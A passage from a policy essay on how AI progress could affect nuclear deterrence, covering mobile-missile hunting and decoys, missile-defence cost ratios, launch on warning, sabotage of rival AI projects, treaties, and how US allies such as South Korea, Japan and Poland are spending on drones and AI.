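Launchers are also harder to find if they drive faster, because the area a launcher could have reached grows with the square of its speed. At 90 km/h instead of 60, the attacker has to search 2.25 times as much ground. Winter-Levy warned that driving faster and cutting radio traffic to avoid interception both make accidents more likely.

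FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) takes the opposing view that technology for hunting mobile missiles is giving the United States and others a growing ability to attack rivals' mobile nuclear forces. That view is stronger if AI makes military engineering about ten times cheaper, as Pimpale argues, because at a tenth of MacDonald's price the satellites would be well within the American budget. But cheaper satellites can still be fooled, so the dispute depends mainly on how well the countermeasures work.

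### A hundred launchers and nine hundred decoys

Suppose a state has 100 launchers and builds nine convincing decoys for each, so that an attacker faces 1,000 possible targets. Even if the attacker knows where each one is and fires a single warhead at it, it needs 1,000 warheads instead of 100. If it needs five warheads per target, as it did above for a launcher it had lost track of for 15 minutes on a known road, it needs 5,000 warheads, nearly three times as many as the United States has deployed, instead of 500.

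Better recognition software would shorten the list of targets but would also dismiss some real launchers. Suppose it correctly dismisses 90 per cent of the 900 decoys and wrongly dismisses 5 per cent of the 100 launchers. The attacker can easily hit the remaining 95 launchers and 90 decoys, but five launchers survive. The attacker could instead set the software to dismiss a vehicle only when it is almost certainly fake. If the software then dismissed half of the decoys and one real launcher in 1,000, there would be about 550 targets and roughly a 10 per cent chance that at least one launcher escaped through this error alone. The decoys can therefore protect the force even if the software identifies many of them.

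Decoys have to be good enough to create doubt. An attacker that has watched a country's launchers for years would soon notice a truck that never leaves its shed. The decoys need drivers, fuel and exercises, and few people can be allowed to know which vehicles are real. This takes ordinary labour, which a state without an AI industry can supply. Decoys can also protect submarines. Winter-Levy said that a navy could play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, or jam the enemy's signals.

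The political scientist James Fearon makes the broadest case for such measures in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, an essay in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that efforts to escape nuclear retaliation will provoke efforts to restore it, and that there are "many, many options, even for a state that does not have AGI". For example, if a general picks a line of attack by tossing coins in private, an AI cannot anticipate the choice, at least until the order goes out. Even if the laws of physics allow the tosses to be predicted, the AI would not have the detailed information it needed to do so.

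Launcher crews could also choose their sites at random. An attacker might learn from years of observation that each of 100 crews spends most of its time at three favourite sites, and aim at those 300 places. If each crew instead chose among 20 sites by rolling dice, the attacker would have to cover 2,000. It could learn from past behaviour where the sites are, but not which ones are in use.

Fearon tests his claim by imagining what a very powerful AI might do and looking for a countermeasure. If it could break into nuclear command systems, a state could disconnect them from outside networks. If it could build a perfect missile shield, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country, perhaps hidden in drug shipments. He has no countermeasure to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but doubts nuclear weapons would be the main worry in that case. This method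 somewhat favours the threatened state, because Fearon can name a countermeasure without showing that a particular government would adopt it in time.

### Deception with AI

A threatened state could also gain from using AI for deception. Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) is the most detailed study of whether AI could make a splendid first strike possible. Fearon summarises Geist's argument and largely agrees with it. To find a whole arsenal, an attacker has to combine faint and partial readings from many sensors into one picture. Geist draws on theoretical computer science to argue that missing information and complexity make this problem unsolvable in practice, however good the computer. But such results usually concern the hardest cases, and an attacker might face an easier one if the defender is careless.

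Geist's point about deception depends less on such theory. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that, on Geist's account, a state could use AI to improve its deceptions enough to offset better surveillance. Software might decide when each decoy moves and what radio traffic goes with it, so that the false pattern resembles a real one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call a system that produces elaborate deceptions a "fog of war machine" and list it among the superweapons that could erode mutual deterrence. A state that used one only to hide its own weapons would strengthen deterrence, because an attacker unsure where they are has good reason to hold back.

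A state would also have trouble defending its computer networks without AI. It can disconnect its command systems or go back to older equipment, but any remaining software may contain flaws, and a rival with better AI would find them sooner. The safest course is to use similar tools to find the flaws first.

Both uses involve small teams of specialists. A government could buy software to test its missile codes or plan the movements of decoys while people continued to run its army, courts and tax offices. Rivalry is supposed to force much more general delegation than this.

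### What it costs to stop a missile

The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. In Pimpale's illustration, a state can add a nuclear missile for $1 million, while its rival needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. Every dollar spent on missiles forces the rival to spend ten, so the rival cannot win by building more interceptors. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and a missile still cost $1 million, the rival would need to spend only ten cents for each dollar. A lagging state that tried to save its deterrent by building more missiles would then run out of money first. Real missiles and interceptors cost far more, but only the ratio matters.

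The illustration assumes one interceptor per missile, but according to Air University's *COTS and Space-Based Missile Defense*, the United States has to fire four of its present interceptors at each incoming missile to meet its own standard. Four interceptors at $100,000 each still cost less than the missile. But if the missile also releases two decoys that the defence cannot tell from the warhead, the defence must fire twelve interceptors, for $1.2 million, and the attacker regains the cost advantage.

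Such decoys can be simple. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2000) examined how a country with a new and basic missile programme could counter the planned American defence. The country could put the warhead inside a balloon and release it among empty balloons, which would look similar and, in space, travel just as fast. It could also wrap the warhead in a chilled cover that hides its heat from the interceptor.

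Winter-Levy thinks the state firing missiles keeps large advantages over missile defences. It can launch from unexpected directions, use hypersonic missiles that manoeuvre in flight, fire many missiles at once, or attack the defences directly. Winter-Levy recommends a paper by Laura Grego on the contest between missiles and defences.

Pimpale's plan relies on interceptors in orbit, and for these the exchange is worse. They have to hit a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases its warheads and decoys. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculate how many a country would need. Their release time is the delay between the missile's launch and the moment the interceptor sets off towards it. How far an interceptor can reach depends on the time left:

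Reach = speed × (burn time − release time)

They consider 4 km a second the most feasible speed. With a release time of 45 seconds, an interceptor can reach 820 km to catch a missile that burns for 250 seconds, but only 220 km to catch one that burns for 100 seconds. Dividing the Earth's surface by the area one interceptor can cover gives a rough count of how many must be in orbit for one to be within reach:

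| Missile | Burn time | Interceptors in orbit per missile, 45-second release | Interceptors in orbit per missile, 15-second release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's SS-18, a Soviet design | about 250 seconds | 240 | 180 |
| Russia's Topol | 186 seconds | 510 | 350 |
| A possible fast-burning missile | 100 seconds | 3,400 | 1,400 |

This simplified version assumes that the interceptors are spread evenly over the globe and that all the missiles launch together from one place. On these figures, a state that added one more missile like the SS-18 would force its rival to put 240 more interceptors into orbit. At Pimpale's reduced price of $100,000 each, they would cost $24 million, compared with $1 million for the missile. Countering one more fast-burning missile would cost $340 million. Stein and colleagues estimate that the rival would also have to replace about a fifth of its interceptors every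 year, because satellites in low orbits fail or fall back to Earth.

Striking first would improve the rival's position, since the rival would then have to stop only the missiles that survived. If the strike destroyed 90 per cent of them, each extra SS-18 would add on average a tenth of a surviving missile, and the cost of offsetting it would fall to $2.4 million. That is still more than the missile costs, but the gap is small enough that a further fall in the price of interceptors could reverse the advantage.

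A threatened state does not need AI to build fast-burning missiles. In 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin suggested that the Soviet Union could build them by accepting a smaller payload. The country with the interceptors would then face the pressure to automate. Against a missile that burns for 100 seconds, cutting the release time from 45 to 15 seconds would let it use fewer than half as many satellites. But Stein and colleagues point out that 15 seconds leaves practically no time for a human decision, and that such a system might fire at a peaceful space launch. The weaker state's cheap countermeasure thus gives the stronger one a reason to let software make a military decision.

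### Adapting in time

Countermeasures protect a state only if it adopts them before its rival can exploit the weakness. The dangerous period Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe could therefore begin because a government responded slowly, even without a sudden leap in AI.

Cheap countermeasures are usually quick. A state could put up nets in months and build decoys in a year or two, while new weapons take far longer. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) gives the example of America's Columbia-class missile submarines. The United States formally began building the first in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Generous, Cook and Pruet, who have worked at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, doubt that the United States could repair its existing forces fast enough if AI sped up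 weapons research. They think it safer to prepare many different ways of delivering a nuclear weapon, including some that the country has developed but never deployed, though they acknowledge that this could start an arms race.

Reacting quickly does not help a state that does not know it is under threat. A state could miss the threat if its rival got better at reading satellite pictures it already had. Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance each year that a rival secretly makes such a breakthrough. A state that waits for evidence before hiding its launchers then has a 26 per cent chance of its arsenal being exposed without its knowledge within ten years. Routinely using nets, decoys and random routes would be safer.

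A state that relied on countermeasures such as decoys could not be sure they worked, because it could not test them against recognition software it had never seen. It could, however, train its own recognition software on commercial satellite images and check whether the decoys fooled it. Even a cautious government therefore has good reason to keep some people who understand AI. They would not need the best models in the world, but a state far behind would learn less from the test.

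### Larger arsenals and faster decisions

The simplest of the costly answers is to build more weapons, as China has done. In 2021, researchers studying commercial satellite images found about 320 missile silos under construction in three fields in northern and western China. China started building them before the recent advances in AI, and analysts usually explain them as a response to American missile defences and accurate weapons.

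Empty silos can protect missiles by drawing warheads away from them. Suppose that 100 of the 320 new silos held missiles, close to the American estimate given earlier, and that the attacker did not know which. It would need 960 warheads to fire three at every silo, and 660 of them would be aimed at empty silos. Under President Carter, the United States planned a similar scheme to move 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters, but President Reagan cancelled it in 1981.

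Building more silos does not by itself take any decision away from people. But because the enemy knows where the silos are, their owner may plan to launch on warning, before enemy warheads land. Launch on warning needs no AI, and when a warning is in doubt, leaders have only minutes to choose between risking the loss of the silos and risking a nuclear war started by mistake. In November 1979 a technician loaded a training exercise into a computer at the American air defence headquarters, and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, which took several minutes, and found no sign of an attack.

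Suppose a state has one serious false alarm every five years, with a 2 per cent chance each time that its leaders believe the alarm and launch. Over 50 years, the chance of an accidental nuclear war is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. If having fewer minutes to check raised the chance per alarm to 6 per cent, the total would be about 46 per cent. These probabilities are invented to illustrate how a policy that protects the arsenal in a real attack raises the risk of accidental war in every year without one.

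Launch on warning also makes it tempting to let software judge whether an alarm is real, since software can do so in seconds. If the software reports high confidence, a leader with five minutes to decide is still formally in charge but has little basis for rejecting its assessment.

A state can also authorize commanders in advance to fire if they lose contact with the capital, as President Eisenhower did in a limited form in the 1950s. People still make the decision, but it moves from an elected leader to officers who may know little about what is happening elsewhere. Winter-Levy counts this among the measures that protect a second strike while making accidents more likely. Of all the answers to counterforce, automated launch comes closest to handing the decision to machines. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, with the Soviet Perimeter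 system as the precedent.

A state could get around a missile shield without a strong AI industry, either with novel delivery systems such as Russia's underwater drone Poseidon or by smuggling in bombs, as Fearon describes. People would decide to launch Poseidon, but it would have to steer itself for much of its journey, probably without contact with its owners, who might be unable to recall it if a crisis ended. Smuggled bombs would be under closer human control but harder to keep safe, because the state would have to trust a few agents with a nuclear weapon inside another country. Ukraine showed that smuggling can work for conventional weapons when it hid drones deep inside Russia before its raid on the Russian bombers.

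Pimpale expects fear of losing the deterrent to cause many of these changes before anyone has built the systems that would justify that fear. Governments that believed a first strike was becoming possible would enlarge their arsenals and make decisions faster. Fearon partly agrees. He thinks states can restore their second-strike capability, but that the arms racing involved would be expensive and dangerous.

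### Sabotage and treaties

A threatened state could instead try to stop its rival from gaining a large lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states will sabotage any AI project that threatens to dominate them, and that the prospect of sabotage will deter such projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state would begin with espionage, then use insiders or hackers to secretly spoil the training of a new model. They cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment machines, as a precedent. If secret sabotage fails, a state might openly attack the cooling or power supply of data centres, and finally bomb the data centres themselves.

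This would let a state answer a threat to its arsenal without touching its nuclear forces, but its own threat has to be believable. A RAND researcher objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would probably be too poor to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. These objections apply most strongly to bombing. Spoiling a training run is cheaper and less likely to start a war, though it may delay the rival by only a few months. Pimpale adds that sabotage works only early, because a rival with a large lead already has the AI systems it needs.

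Sabotage leaves decisions with people but may push them to decide quickly. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the RAND collection, notes that AI progress can change the strategic situation within weeks or months. He fears that a state that believes its deterrent is about to fail might feel compelled to strike first on incomplete information. If Fearon is right that cheap countermeasures will preserve the ability to retaliate, that state would have much less reason to strike first.

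A treaty would give governments more time to decide. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences, which helped keep both vulnerable to retaliation, but the United States withdrew in 2002. Pimpale suggests limits on satellite constellations, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. He doubts that a country with a large lead would accept them, because only the lagging side would gain.

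That overlooks a benefit to the leader. A rival that fears for its arsenal may adopt launch on warning or an automatic system, and the leader's cities are the likely target of a mistaken launch. So a leader that could not be sure of destroying every weapon would gain something from leaving its rival's arsenal secure. Verification is the harder problem, because each side can count satellites and interceptors in orbit but cannot easily check how well the other's software analyzes the images it already has. A treaty could limit the large, visible projects in Pimpale's plan, but each state would still have to protect itself against hidden progress with its own nets and decoys.

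## Allies under another state's nuclear protection

More than 30 countries rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, among them Germany, Poland, Japan and South Korea. They cannot keep that protection working by hiding launchers or building decoys, because the United States owns the weapons and decides whether to use them. The argument that nuclear deterrence weakens competitive selection applies to these countries only to the extent that their governments trust the American promise to protect them.

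### Why a borrowed deterrent is weaker

A promise to retaliate for a nuclear attack on an ally becomes harder to believe once the enemy's missiles can reach the protector. The protector would be risking cities that are still standing, whereas a state that retaliates for a nuclear attack on its own cities has already lost them.

Western Europe faced this problem in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union developed intercontinental missiles, and South Korea faces it now. Lind and Press (2025), in *US-South Korea Nuclear Sharing*, argue that the American promise to South Korea will soon be hard to defend logically unless the United States can reliably disarm North Korea. They cite a poll in which only 39 per cent of South Koreans believed the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them. Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's policy chief, once said he saw no way an American president would risk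 losing five cities over something North Korea did. In office he has been more reassuring, telling NATO defence ministers in February 2026, "We will continue to provide the U.S. extended nuclear deterrent" (The Cipher Brief, *The Nuclear Umbrella is Bent, Not Broken*).

Rühle (2026), in *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that critics are wrong to ask whether a president would accept the destruction of New York to defend Seoul. No president would agree to that in advance, and the United States has never promised it. It has only refused to rule out a nuclear response, and on Waltz's reasoning even a small chance of one can be enough to deter an attack.

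An ally wants much better odds that its protector will keep its promise than it takes to deter the enemy. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the late 1960s, later wrote that it took 5 per cent credibility to deter the Russians and 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans. An ally may therefore arm heavily because it doubts a promise that is deterring its enemy.

### Two opposite predictions

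*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) makes the classic argument that protected allies will spend less on defence. It treats deterrence as a public good, which protects every member of an alliance whoever pays for it. Suppose a large country would buy 20 units of defence on its own and a small one would buy 5. If they form an alliance and the large country still buys 20, the small one already has more defence than it would have bought, so it buys none. The alliance also ends up with too little defence, because neither country counts the benefit its forces provide to the other.

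This example assumes that the small country can count on all of its protector's forces. If it counts on only some of them, it has to make up the difference:

Ally's own forces = forces it wants − 20 × share of the protector's forces it counts on

The table applies this to a mild threat and a severe one, on the assumption that the protector always buys 20 units. The ally wants 5 units in total against the mild threat and 15 against the severe one.

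| Share of the protector's forces the ally counts on | Ally buys under a mild threat | Ally buys under a severe threat |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 5 |
| 25% | 0 | 10 |
| 10% | 3 | 13 |
| 0% | 5 | 15 |

An ally facing a severe threat buys forces of its own even if it only moderately doubts its protector, but under a mild threat it can distrust its protector a great deal and still spend nothing.

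Olson and Zeckhauser tested their theory on NATO in 1964. Larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their output on defence, with a rank correlation of 0.49. The United States spent 9 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Portugal, the second-smallest economy, spent 7.7 per cent while fighting an independence movement in Angola, a war outside NATO's purpose. Olson and Zeckhauser also expected free riding to fade in periods of exceptional insecurity, and thought allies that distrusted one another would keep larger forces. A later study of 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007, summarised in PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances*, found little evidence that small members ride free.

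If free riding extends to technology, a protected ally can leave the expensive work on military AI to its protector and adopt the technology later, or not at all. But an ally also has reasons to do this work itself. It may doubt its protector's promise, and even a trusted nuclear promise does not stop small attacks, in line with the stability-instability paradox. In 2010 North Korea shelled a South Korean island and killed four people, and in September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland.

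The third is pressure from the protector. Olson and Zeckhauser observed that a large power loses its best means of bargaining when it signs an alliance treaty, because it can no longer threaten to leave a stingy ally undefended. President Trump has revived that threat by treating the NATO treaty as conditional. At The Hague in June 2025, NATO members pledged to spend 5 per cent of their output on defence and security by 2035, with 3.5 points for core military spending and up to 1.5 for related needs such as roads, bridges and cyber defence. Under the latest American defence strategy, European allies are to carry the weight of conventional deterrence, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026). The United States is thus offering nuclear protection while asking allies for more conventional forces,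 which are the forces AI is most likely to change.

### Spending and automation in five allies

For decades the free-riding prediction was fairly accurate. Japan held its defence spending to about 1 per cent of output from the 1970s until 2022, and in 2014 only three of NATO's 28 members reached 2 per cent. Spending has since risen quickly under the same nuclear umbrella. The table uses the latest budgets and plans, which define defence in slightly different ways.

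| Ally | Defence spending, share of output | Active forces | AI and uncrewed programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | about 2.3% (2027 budget) | about 450,000 | Army TIGER units, which mix soldiers with drones and robots; medium-altitude drones |
| Japan | about 1.9%, including the coast guard | about 220,000 | SHIELD coastal defence drones; an "AI orchestrator" to combine several AI systems |
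| Poland | about 4.8% (2026 plan) | about 215,000 | Warmate attack drones; SAN counter-drone system |
| Lithuania | about 5.4% (2026 plan) | about 20,000 | Part of a planned "drone wall" of sensors and interceptors along NATO's eastern border |
| Germany | about 2.5% (2026 budget) | about 185,000 | HX-2 and Virtus attack drones; Uranos KI, an AI surveillance system for its brigade in Lithuania |

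None of the five is ignoring military AI. South Korea's parliament approved 72.6 trillion won ($54.7 billion) for defence in 2027, a rise of 7.3 per cent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Defense budget for 2027 at record 72.6 trillion won*. Spending linked to self-reliance and to taking over wartime command of South Korean forces from the United States rose by 32.1 per cent to 11.9 trillion won. That rise makes up nearly three-fifths of the total increase. Doubt about the United States explains some of it, but South Korean governments have sought wartime command since the 2000s.

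Japan's defence ministry wants to become "the organisation that makes the greatest use of unmanned assets in the world", as quoted in Shephard Media's *Japan's FY2027 budget bets on stand-off systems to offset demographic decline*. Under a draft plan, Japan would buy about 52,000 uncrewed systems over five years, according to Zhang (2026), *Japan's reported target of 52,000 unmanned systems raises questions*, a Chinese state newspaper article that relays the Japanese agency Kyodo. ABC News' *Japan to beef up its defense with drones, AI and missiles* (2026) describes a command platform in which AI would help to assess the battlefield and choose targets. Japan may build the platform partly on American AI, and would then depend on the United States for both nuclear protection and command software.

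The Japanese defence ministry's formal request for fiscal 2027 was only 0.9 per cent higher than this year's budget. But it left out the cost of about 160 projects, so the final figure should be higher (Avcioglu 2026, *Japan seeks record $56B defense budget amid military buildup*).

The European cases suggest that distance from Russia matters more than nuclear protection. Lithuania, Poland, Germany and Spain all belong to NATO and rely on the same arsenal. Lithuania and Poland, which border Russian territory, plan to spend about twice as much of their output on defence as Germany. Spain, at the other end of Europe, said at The Hague that about 2.1 per cent would be enough. Finland and Sweden gained American nuclear protection when they joined NATO in 2023 and 2024, and both have raised their spending since. Olson and Zeckhauser expected this in a period of exceptional insecurity, but it makes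 free riding a poor guide to what threatened allies do now.

A frightened ally does not necessarily replace people with machines. Poland has ordered hundreds of American and South Korean tanks along with its drones, and it wants a force of 300,000.

### Recruits, Ukraine and industry

These governments mostly give reasons for automating that are unrelated to the nuclear umbrella. In South Korea the main one is a shortage of young men. The country had about 230,000 men aged 20 in 2025, enough to supply 345,000 conscripts at any time if all of them served for 18 months. Only about 118,000 boys were born in 2023, so the same rule would supply about 177,000 in the early 2040s. The Korea Times' *Defense ministry seeks 8.2% budget increase for 2027 amid OPCON transition* (2026) reports that the ministry ties its plan for a force built around AI and uncrewed systems to this decline. Japan is also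 short of personnel, with about 27,000 of its 247,000 military posts unfilled.

However, a government short of recruits could accept a smaller army instead of automating if it felt safe. South Korea is trying to replace the missing soldiers because it thinks it still needs the military strength they provided, and it might think so less if it had more faith in its protector. It is therefore hard to tell from the current figures how much of the automation is due to demography and how much to doubt about the protector.

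The 1970s offer a cleaner test because South Korea had plenty of recruits then. President Nixon told allies to take the main responsibility for their own defence and withdrew about 20,000 American troops from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee responded by starting a nuclear weapons programme, which Lind and Press say he gave up under American pressure in return for security assurances. In 1974 he also began a long programme to modernise his conventional forces. Park had other reasons to arm, since North Korea had sent commandos to kill him in 1968, but doubt about a protector can evidently push an ally to modernise even when it has enough recruits.

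The war in Ukraine has had a similar effect on allies with very different views of the United States. Japan's ministry cites Ukraine's drones as its model and says cheap uncrewed weapons would save money and lives. Industrial policy is another motive. South Korea will double its spending on AI and semiconductors in 2027, and President Lee Jae Myung wants to use the technology to create a "smart, elite force" (Shin, 2026, *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*). Germany's drone orders go largely to young German companies such as Helsing and Stark. These motives would remain even if every ally completely trusted the nuclear umbrella.

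The size of the nuclear effect is therefore uncertain. Doubt about the United States probably explains more of the rise in allies' total spending, and of their desire to command and supply their own forces, than of their choice to buy drones rather than tanks.

### The alternatives to automation

An ally that doubts its protector could build its own nuclear weapons. Lind and Press report a 2022 survey in which 71 per cent of South Koreans supported a national arsenal, though only about a third of the country's elite did. Lind and Press consider an arsenal the only option that fully solves the problem, because South Korea would decide for itself whether to retaliate. It already has aircraft that could deliver the weapons, the F-16 and F-35, and could legally leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty by citing North Korea's arsenal. Possible consequences include Chinese sanctions, a break with the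 United States, and a North Korean attack before the weapons were ready.

A new South Korean arsenal might not be secure either. Lind and Press imagine bombs in vaults at air bases and, later, missiles on submarines. The vaults would be at known locations within range of North Korean and Chinese missiles, so the force would depend on submarines that do not yet carry nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons would not rule out small attacks, as India has found, so South Korea would still want modern conventional forces.

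Sharing American nuclear weapons would cost an ally less than building its own. NATO already does this with the American bombs in Europe, and Germany ordered F-35s in 2022 to keep its part in delivering them. Lind and Press recommend a similar arrangement for South Korea. But an American president would still have to authorize the weapons' use, and South Koreans doubt that a president would. Rühle finds it odd to call the American umbrella broken and then propose that South Korea share it. The strongest case for sharing may be that it would train South Korean pilots and crews for a national arsenal they might one day need, but an American government might refuse for the same reason.

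Japan is considering a smaller step. Its long-standing principles forbid it to possess, produce or admit nuclear weapons. News On Japan's *Japan Considers Emergency Exception to Nuclear Weapons Ban* reports that when the government revises its security documents at the end of 2026, it may decide to allow the weapons into the country in an emergency. Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament in October that the principles still stood but that there was room to discuss their wording. Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency, and its report is based on the Japanese newspaper Nikkei.

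European allies can also turn to France and Britain. The French offer of 2026 includes joint exercises and visits by French nuclear-capable aircraft, but no share in the decision to fire. A war in Poland or Germany might matter more to France than to the United States, because it would be closer. But France's arsenal is less than a tenth the size of the American one, and Rühle points out that European protection would come without the support of American conventional forces. Germany or Poland would still have to ask whether a French president would risk a nuclear strike on Paris to defend them.

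The remaining alternative is counterforce with conventional weapons, which Desmaele and Cooper (2026), in *A hole in the nuclear umbrella*, look to as a way to strengthen deterrence in Europe. South Korea already has such a plan, called Kill Chain, to destroy North Korean missiles before they are launched. South Korean forces would have to find mobile launchers and strike them within minutes, which creates strong pressure to let software pick the targets. An ally without nuclear weapons may therefore have more reason to delegate targeting decisions to software than a state that can wait and retaliate with nuclear weapons.

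### How AI-enabled counterforce would change the promise

Better tools for finding enemy weapons could make the American promise to South Korea easier to believe. If North Korea had ten missiles able to reach American cities and the United States fired four interceptors at each, then at the hit rate given earlier each missile would have about a 4 per cent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one got through would be about 34 per cent. If AI first helped the United States reach a 90 per cent chance of destroying each missile on the ground, the chance of at least one getting through would fall to about 4 per cent. A president might accept a 4 per cent risk for an ally but not a 34 per cent risk. These figures assume that failures are independent and that North Korea neither builds more missiles nor uses decoys, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

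This kind of damage limitation would protect Americans far better than South Koreans. If North Korea aimed its other 50 or so warheads at South Korea and Japan, destroying 90 per cent of them would still leave about five. The strike would also work best if it came first, so an ally might worry less about the United States abandoning it and more about the United States starting a nuclear war on its territory. *The Problem of Extended Deterrence in NATO* (1991) describes allies as swinging between these two fears. South Korea might then automate its own surveillance and command systems to have a say in the decision.

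China's arsenal is much larger and better hidden than North Korea's, so AI would do less to restore confidence in the American promise to protect Japan. If China's forces keep growing faster than American sensors improve, Japan will have more reason to doubt that promise, whatever happens in Korea.

AI could also make the protector's own weapons easier to find. A state that feared losing its arsenal would be reluctant to use any of it for someone else, and its allies would know that. The danger is remote for the United States but greater for Britain and France, which each have perhaps one submarine at sea. If Russia learned to track those submarines, it could undermine British and French promises of protection to Germany and Poland without attacking anyone. European allies relying on the submarines would need to know how well hidden they were, but navies seldom share that information even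 with allies.
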